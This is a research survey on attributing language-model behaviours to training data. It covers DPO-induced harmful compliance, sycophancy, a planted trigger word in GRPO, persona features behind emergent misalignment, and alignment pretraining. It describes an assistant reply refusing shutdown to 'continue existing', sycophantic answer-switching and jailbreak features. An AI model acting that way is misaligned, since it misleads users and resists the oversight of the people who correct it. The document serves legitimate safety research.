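In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a flaw that nobody had deliberately introduced. Before DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them on their own but often complied when they came with a formatting instruction. Its rate of compliance with a request to spread false information about a competitor rose from 0% to 95% when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

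They took 150 prompts of this kind and subtracted the average activations on the old model's refusals from those on the new model's harmful answers, which gave a direction for the behaviour. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen one, then ranked the pairs by how similar this difference was to the direction. Like other activation scores, this one has to be validated by retraining.

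| Change to the preference data | Fall in the rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Swapping worked better than deletion, as linear response predicts, though it slightly lowered a mathematics score. The intervention in the last row is much larger than the others. If all 20 models appeared equally often, it would remove about 37% of the pairs, whereas 30,000 pairs are 8%.

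Once Xiao and Aranguri had built the direction, scoring the whole dataset with it cost about $30. A gradient method cost about $320 and a language model judge $500. Both did worse than the activation score when they removed 30,000 pairs, but better at the smallest removal tested. The gradient method used compressed gradients without a curvature correction, so the comparison is weak evidence about the more accurate influence methods.

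This behaviour may have been unusually easy to filter. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused, so their relevance was obvious. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* also reports that refusal was the only behaviour that filtering removed from ordinary fine-tuning data. Training on coding examples alone did not increase refusal, but adding the documents that the paper's methods ranked highest for it did.

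### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried the same activation method on sycophancy without success in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 different replies, such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked of about 260,000 pairs did not reduce the rate after DPO.

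A further test makes it less likely that a wrong choice of pairs is the whole explanation. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from one half of the dataset produced the full level of sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data without lowering it. There were also no overt examples of sycophancy to find. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never gave in wrongly in those. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones.

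Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic in their test. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped gave 0.6%. Across 15 further runs with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training the model to imitate only the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

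The contrast between deletion and swapping resembles the earlier example of two duplicates, where the derivative was zero although the two together caused the behaviour. If a quarter of the data is enough, deleting any one pair from the full set has an effect close to zero, and a ranking of single pairs will be mostly noise. It is better to attribute the behaviour to a kind of data, here the pairs written by those two models. A susceptibility with those pairs as the probe distribution would measure their effect as a group, though nobody has computed one for this case.

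Preference training does not always increase sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared training stages of several open models and found that sycophancy was largely in place before the preference stage, which often added little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Blank and colleagues' results on a second model, Tülu 3 8B, help reconcile these findings. The model's original preference stage slightly lowered sycophancy, but when they rewrote the answers with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

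### When the model writes its own data

Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage, which is how much higher its reward was than expected. GRPO, a popular version, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so an answer's effect on the update depends on the other answers in its group. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, and four equal rewards give no update.

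Upweighting one answer also changes which answers the model samples later, and so which ones receive rewards. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability $p = \sigma(w)$, and a faulty scorer rewards harmful answers with 1 and safe ones with 0. If training subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, a batch with a share $q$ of harmful answers moves the weight by $\eta\,q(1-q)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A derivative that holds the data fixed treats $q$ as a constant, so a small early push to $w$ passes through each later round unchanged. In fact $q$ follows $p$, and each round multiplies the push by

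$$1 + \eta\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

With $\eta = 1$ and a starting probability of 0.1, the push is 2.3 times its original size after ten rounds. A derivative that holds the data fixed captures none of this growth.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived a formula that includes both routes. Its optimisation effect is the change a push makes to the gradients on later data, as in unrolled differentiation, and its sampling effect is the change to the data themselves. They tested the formula on two simulated robots by deleting random subsets of the training records, retraining with newly sampled data, and computing linear datamodeling scores.

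| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The sampling effect added almost nothing, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the effect had little time to build up. In the example above, it would add only 7% after one round. Liu, Tang and colleagues prove that the effect stays relatively small under certain conditions, including step sizes that shrink over time, but they caution that it may matter more elsewhere. Even their best scores are low. In a lunar landing game, they found records that looked harmful over a short horizon but helped in the long run, so the sign of an influence can depend on the horizon.

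An earlier framework, *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of changing training data by analysing one round at a time, since the data within a round are already fixed. It uses TracIn to score each record's effect on either the probability of a chosen action or an estimate of the total reward. The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates, such as a positive estimate for a move away from the goal.

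Hu and colleagues then removed harmful records in every round before training on the rest. On standard control and navigation tasks, this matched the ordinary method's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion weights to be less toxic, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter. Removing records at random did much worse. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, similarly dropped a model's sampled answers if their gradients opposed those of human-written reasoning, which improved the model's results on most reasoning tasks.

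These are good results for making training more efficient, but they do not show where a finished model's behaviour came from. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because a record's later effects pass through data that the framework leaves out.

### A planted trigger word

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution can find the answers that taught a model a known, harmless behaviour, which was replying with the nonsense word "QZXBT" to prompts containing "frobnitz". Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples of this for 200 steps, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The answers to find were those that received the bonus.

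An earlier, closely matched set of runs suggests that the rewarded answers are a cause of the behaviour. Removing them and retraining lowered its rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. The bonus was available throughout training in those runs.

The main results, which come from a set of tests called BehaviorTrace, were:

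| Measurement | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts answered with the trigger word | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Precision of the best targeted method across steps | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Precision of gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Precision expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| AUC of gradient direction for single answers | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| AUC of gradient size for single answers | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
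| Token-level similarity to a target in context | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Token-level similarity to an artificial target | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

Precision is the share of the selected answers that had received the bonus. The targeted methods, which included versions of TracIn and TRAK, achieved more than four times the precision expected by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the trigger word, did about as well. Under GRPO, a group contributes to the gradient only if its rewards differ, and the bonus made them differ. Large gradients therefore marked the steps where the bonus was active, regardless of what the model had learned from the answers. Within the period when the model was learning, every method was close to chance. This was almost unavoidable because the test stored one gradient for all the answers in a step, so the methods could not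 distinguish between them.

Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each answer, using new answers sampled from a checkpoint at step 100. By then, 82% to 93% of the answers contained the trigger word. An answer without it was unusual and so had a low probability under the model. Fluency, measured by the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, therefore predicted which answers contained the word at least as well as any gradient method in the same sample. On seed 2, the AUC was 0.724 for fluency and 0.669 for the better measure of gradient direction.

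The AUC figures in the table are corrected for fluency. Gradient direction was no better than chance on seed 0, beat gradient size on seed 1, and did worse than gradient size on seed 2. Sampling new answers from the same seed 1 model lowered gradient direction's score from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A study with a single run could have reported success or failure depending on luck.

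Nautiyal compared the gradient for the trigger word alone with a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's own answers, and the two were similar on all three seeds. An artificial target, with the word at the start of a reply, gave similarities near or below zero. The signal may get lost in a whole answer because the trigger takes up only a few of its tokens. It is unclear whether token-level gradients help with a disposition like sycophancy, which is spread over a whole answer.

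The study had one author and tested one small model with one training algorithm. The supervised warm-up had already taught the model some of the association, and a plain text search would also have found nearly all the relevant answers. The results therefore show that a score several times better than chance can arise without tracing the behaviour at all, but not that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally.

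### Tracing a habit to a reward

Sometimes the useful thing to trace is the reward. Suppose training reaches the best trade-off between a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. The probability of an answer is then proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which has the same form as a posterior. Adding a second reward $r'$ with a small weight $h$ changes the average of an observable $\phi$ at the rate

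$$\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, r')$$

where the covariance is over the model's own answers to the prompt. This includes the sampling effect, because the final distribution doesn't depend on the path taken to it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar comparison, made after OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of datasets, so the covariance in the formula was mostly positive.

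The formula treats each prompt separately, so it does not explain why the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where this reward never applied. Mentions in those answers rose by nearly the same proportion, presumably because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Some of the model's outputs had also become fine-tuning data, which could have passed the habit on to later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but reports no run that changed only the reward, so the size of the reward's contribution is unknown.

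### Controls for a claim about a goal

Nautiyal gives a checklist for attribution in reinforcement learning. With the other evidence, it suggests that anyone who claims to have traced a goal to particular answers or rewards should do the following:

- Show that the scores beat rankings by gradient size, by fluency, and by a text search or a language model judge.
- Check that the stored gradients can distinguish the answers in question and cover the weights that matter. An early version of Nautiyal's code recorded only the first 65,536 weights, which excluded the trigger word altogether.
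- Build the target from text where the behaviour actually occurs.
- Repeat the analysis with several training seeds and several fresh samples of answers from each model.
- Remove the credited answers or the suspected reward and retrain, letting the model sample new answers from that point on. Compare the result with a random removal of the same size.
- Test the retrained models in situations where the supposed goal and its likeliest rivals call for different actions.

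BehaviorTrace did not need the last of these, because a trigger word is only a habit. It is essential for a goal, because removing the credited answers would weaken every goal they supported.

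## Tracing dispositions to pretraining documents

Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all start from a pretrained model, and some of the finished assistant's dispositions probably began in pretraining. Tracing them to particular documents is much harder than tracing behaviour to fine-tuning examples. A pretraining corpus can hold trillions of tokens, and many developers don't disclose theirs. Testing a suspect group of documents by retraining without them means repeating pretraining, which few researchers can afford. Later training also alters what pretraining taught, so a document may affect the finished assistant differently from how it affects the pretrained model.

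Web text also contains many near-duplicates, and each can look unnecessary while the others remain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution with invented facts, so that the model could learn them only from known documents. Redundant documents and distractors both made attribution less accurate.

Even scoring the documents takes a lot of computation. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC, the standard approximation to the inverse Hessian, took 145 hours on one H100 GPU for a model with 1 billion weights. Switching to a model with 160 million weights and taking some shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, a trillion tokens would still take 7,500 GPU hours.

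### A reply that objects to being shut down

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million weights. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". The researchers searched for the pretraining passages that most increased the log-probability of this reply.

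For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a ship's crew to stay. The second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages concerned bishops in colonial America and a coalition government in Israel. These passages shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing".

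Other queries showed the same change with model size. In one, the assistant planned to make paperclips until resources ran out, and in another it said it wanted to become superintelligent. One of the small model's top passages was the word "paper" repeated many times, while the largest model's top passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data. They consider this only weak evidence that such replies don't come from sophisticated planning, because a planning ability could come from many documents that each contribute too little to rank highly.

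No single passage had much effect. An influence of 0.1 means that adding one copy of a passage would raise the probability of the whole reply by about 10%, and scores above 0.1 were rare. So although the Hal scene is strikingly relevant, deleting it would probably change very little.

The researchers did not retrain any model to check the rankings. They compared their estimates with the proximal problem, which keeps the weights near their trained values, and only for models with up to 810 million weights. The calculation covered only the feed-forward layers and a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens (about 5 billion tokens). It also used pretrained models, whereas the assistant that wrote the reply was larger and had been fine-tuned. The results therefore bear on how such a reply became possible, but not on why the assistant gave it.

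The lists may also look more meaningful than the raw scores because the examples shown usually exclude passages whose influence came from just a few tokens. The researchers left these passages out because they often seemed irrelevant, but could not tell whether their scores were errors or real effects.

Since then, attribution has scaled further on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. *LoRIF* applied influence functions to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, storing compressed gradients to avoid recomputing them for each new query. *GRASP* (2026) addresses pretraining, but it predicts which subsets of the data would be most useful for later tasks rather than tracing where a disposition came from.

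### Persona features and the documents that activate them

Emergent misalignment may strengthen something the model had already learned in pretraining. One candidate is a persona feature, a direction in the model's activations that represents a kind of character, such as a toxic one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for these features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, then searched for web documents that might explain them.

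They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and separately on sound advice about the same subject. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how much more active each was in the version trained on harmful advice. Most of the top features had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers selected about 30 per model that had one, including features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation.

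They then added each feature's direction to the activations of a model without the harmful training. About a fifth of the selected features made the model give misaligned but coherent answers. The strongest, a jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 16%. Features chosen at random from the same rankings almost never had this effect, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the result.

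Steering can show that a feature controls the behaviour, but not which documents created the feature. The developers of the four models have not released their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web documents from an open corpus. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation. Many of the top documents described villains, domination or violence presented as self-defence. For the sarcasm features, the top documents were mocking or cynical writing on many topics.

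This ranking retrieves text to which the trained model responds in a certain way. It does not estimate how the model would differ if that text had carried more weight in training. A document written after the model's release could rank first, although the model cannot have learned from it. Kowal and colleagues derived a similar score from the influence formula, but only through drastic simplifications, so a high score is just a reason to test a document.

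Vetter and colleagues ran such a test by fine-tuning on documents they had found for three of the features. A language model wrote a user prompt to fit each document and lightly edited the document to serve as the answer. In another version, the language model wrote a new question and answer merely inspired by the document. The table shows the misalignment rates for two models, each trained on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate.

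| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked documents, lightly edited | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on top-ranked documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The edited documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so even their low misalignment rates are not clear successes. The synthetic pairs damaged coherence much less. The comparison with random documents suggests that the content of the top-ranked documents contributed to the misalignment, though all runs used the same seed.

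The failure with human-written text is weak evidence about pretraining. A pretrained model learns from villain stories alongside many other kinds of text, before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. In this test, a finished chat model learned to answer users with what was essentially a web page, and its incoherent answers suggest that the format was a large part of the problem. The stories could have helped create the persona features and still failed this test. The failure does show that a high activation score is not enough to identify text that causes misalignment in fine-tuning.

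The synthetic pairs leave a similar gap because they contain new text written by a language model. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such pairs may connect the assistant to a persona it learned in pretraining rather than teach it a new one. Testing where the persona came from would require adding or removing the documents during pretraining, which was beyond their budget.

### Pretraining again with different text about AI

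In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining data to test whether text that portrays AI as dangerous makes a model behave that way. They chose the documents by topic, not by attribution. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final phase of pretraining on higher-quality data.

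One version used the ordinary data. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, which was about 9% of the total, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The last two versions used the ordinary data plus synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

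The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
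| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The effect also appeared in scenarios without matching documents, so the model probably had not just memorised answers. However, guessing would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% may reflect indifference between the two actions more than a preference for misbehaviour. Each version was trained only once, so the 6-point rise is uncertain, but the drop from 45% to 9% is very large.

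Adding about 500 million tokens of synthetic text near the end of pretraining changed the pretrained model's choices more than adding ten times as much throughout. Summing ordinary influence scores, which ignore order, would predict that the smaller addition had only about a tenth of the larger one's effect.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although those examples had increased misalignment before this training. An attribution method that is right about the pretrained model could therefore be wrong about the assistant developers make from it.

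### How later training changes the effect

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing more directly. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only near the end. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained on the reflections throughout followed the written values more closely and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

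The advantage in those dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion. For resistance to jailbreaks, late reflections worked at least as well. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning answers did not match the persona in the reflections, so the influence of a pretraining document can depend on data the model is trained on much later.

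OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that the effects of Tice and colleagues' documents were less durable. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad examples, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good examples still led to better choices than the bad ones, but the difference was smaller.

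In more realistic chats and tasks, the model trained on examples of good AI behavior did not consistently do better than the one trained on examples of bad behavior. In chats, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI alignment might help by making the topic more prominent to the model, whether the AI systems in the documents behave well or badly.

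A small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data can also override earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later called for different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

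The two models still described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. An attribution study that used such statements as its observable would miss the change in behaviour. It could correctly trace the model's statements about the charter to midtraining without explaining the model's choices.

### Comparing attribution with retraining

Attribution is meant to predict results like those of these experiments, but no published study seems to have compared its predictions with such results for misalignment that begins in pretraining. Tice and colleagues list attribution as future work. The closest comparison is Coalson and colleagues' study of toxic language. They trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, used influence functions to rank the training examples by their effect on toxic replies, and retrained from scratch without the highest-ranked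 ones.

Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21%. Long documents were one problem, because they could rank highly due to common words such as "the", or contain only a few toxic words in mostly harmless text.

The researchers got better results by subtracting the influence on harmless replies and scoring each token separately. They then penalised the model during training for predicting the 2% of tokens they had selected as most harmful, which reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. But pushing the model away from those tokens is a stronger intervention than deleting them, so this result does not show that influence scores can predict the effect of deletion. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a simple token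 classifier might do as well once the computation used for attribution is taken into account.

Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one kind of change to the data doesn't establish the effect of another. Tice and colleagues' most effective change was adding new documents, which a ranking of the original corpus could not have included. The influence formula can still score documents that were never in the training data, and Grosse and colleagues used it to score invented sentences.

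Tice and colleagues have released their models and data, so researchers could make the missing comparison. They could use the ordinary model to estimate how each kind of document affects the margin between the misaligned and aligned actions, then check those estimates against the other three versions. Each version took about 20,000 GPU hours to pretrain. At the rates Coalson and colleagues report, scoring all 550 billion tokens would take about 80,000 GPU hours with the 1-billion-weight model, or about 4,000 with the smaller model and the shortcuts.

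Scoring only a few thousand documents of each kind would take much less compute, but an average over such a small sample could be badly wrong. Grosse and colleagues found that a few passages had far more influence than the rest, and for the shutdown query, the distribution they fitted to the highest scores had infinite variance. The comparison would also have to include the models after fine-tuning and preference training, in which the stories of badly behaved AI lowered the misalignment rate.
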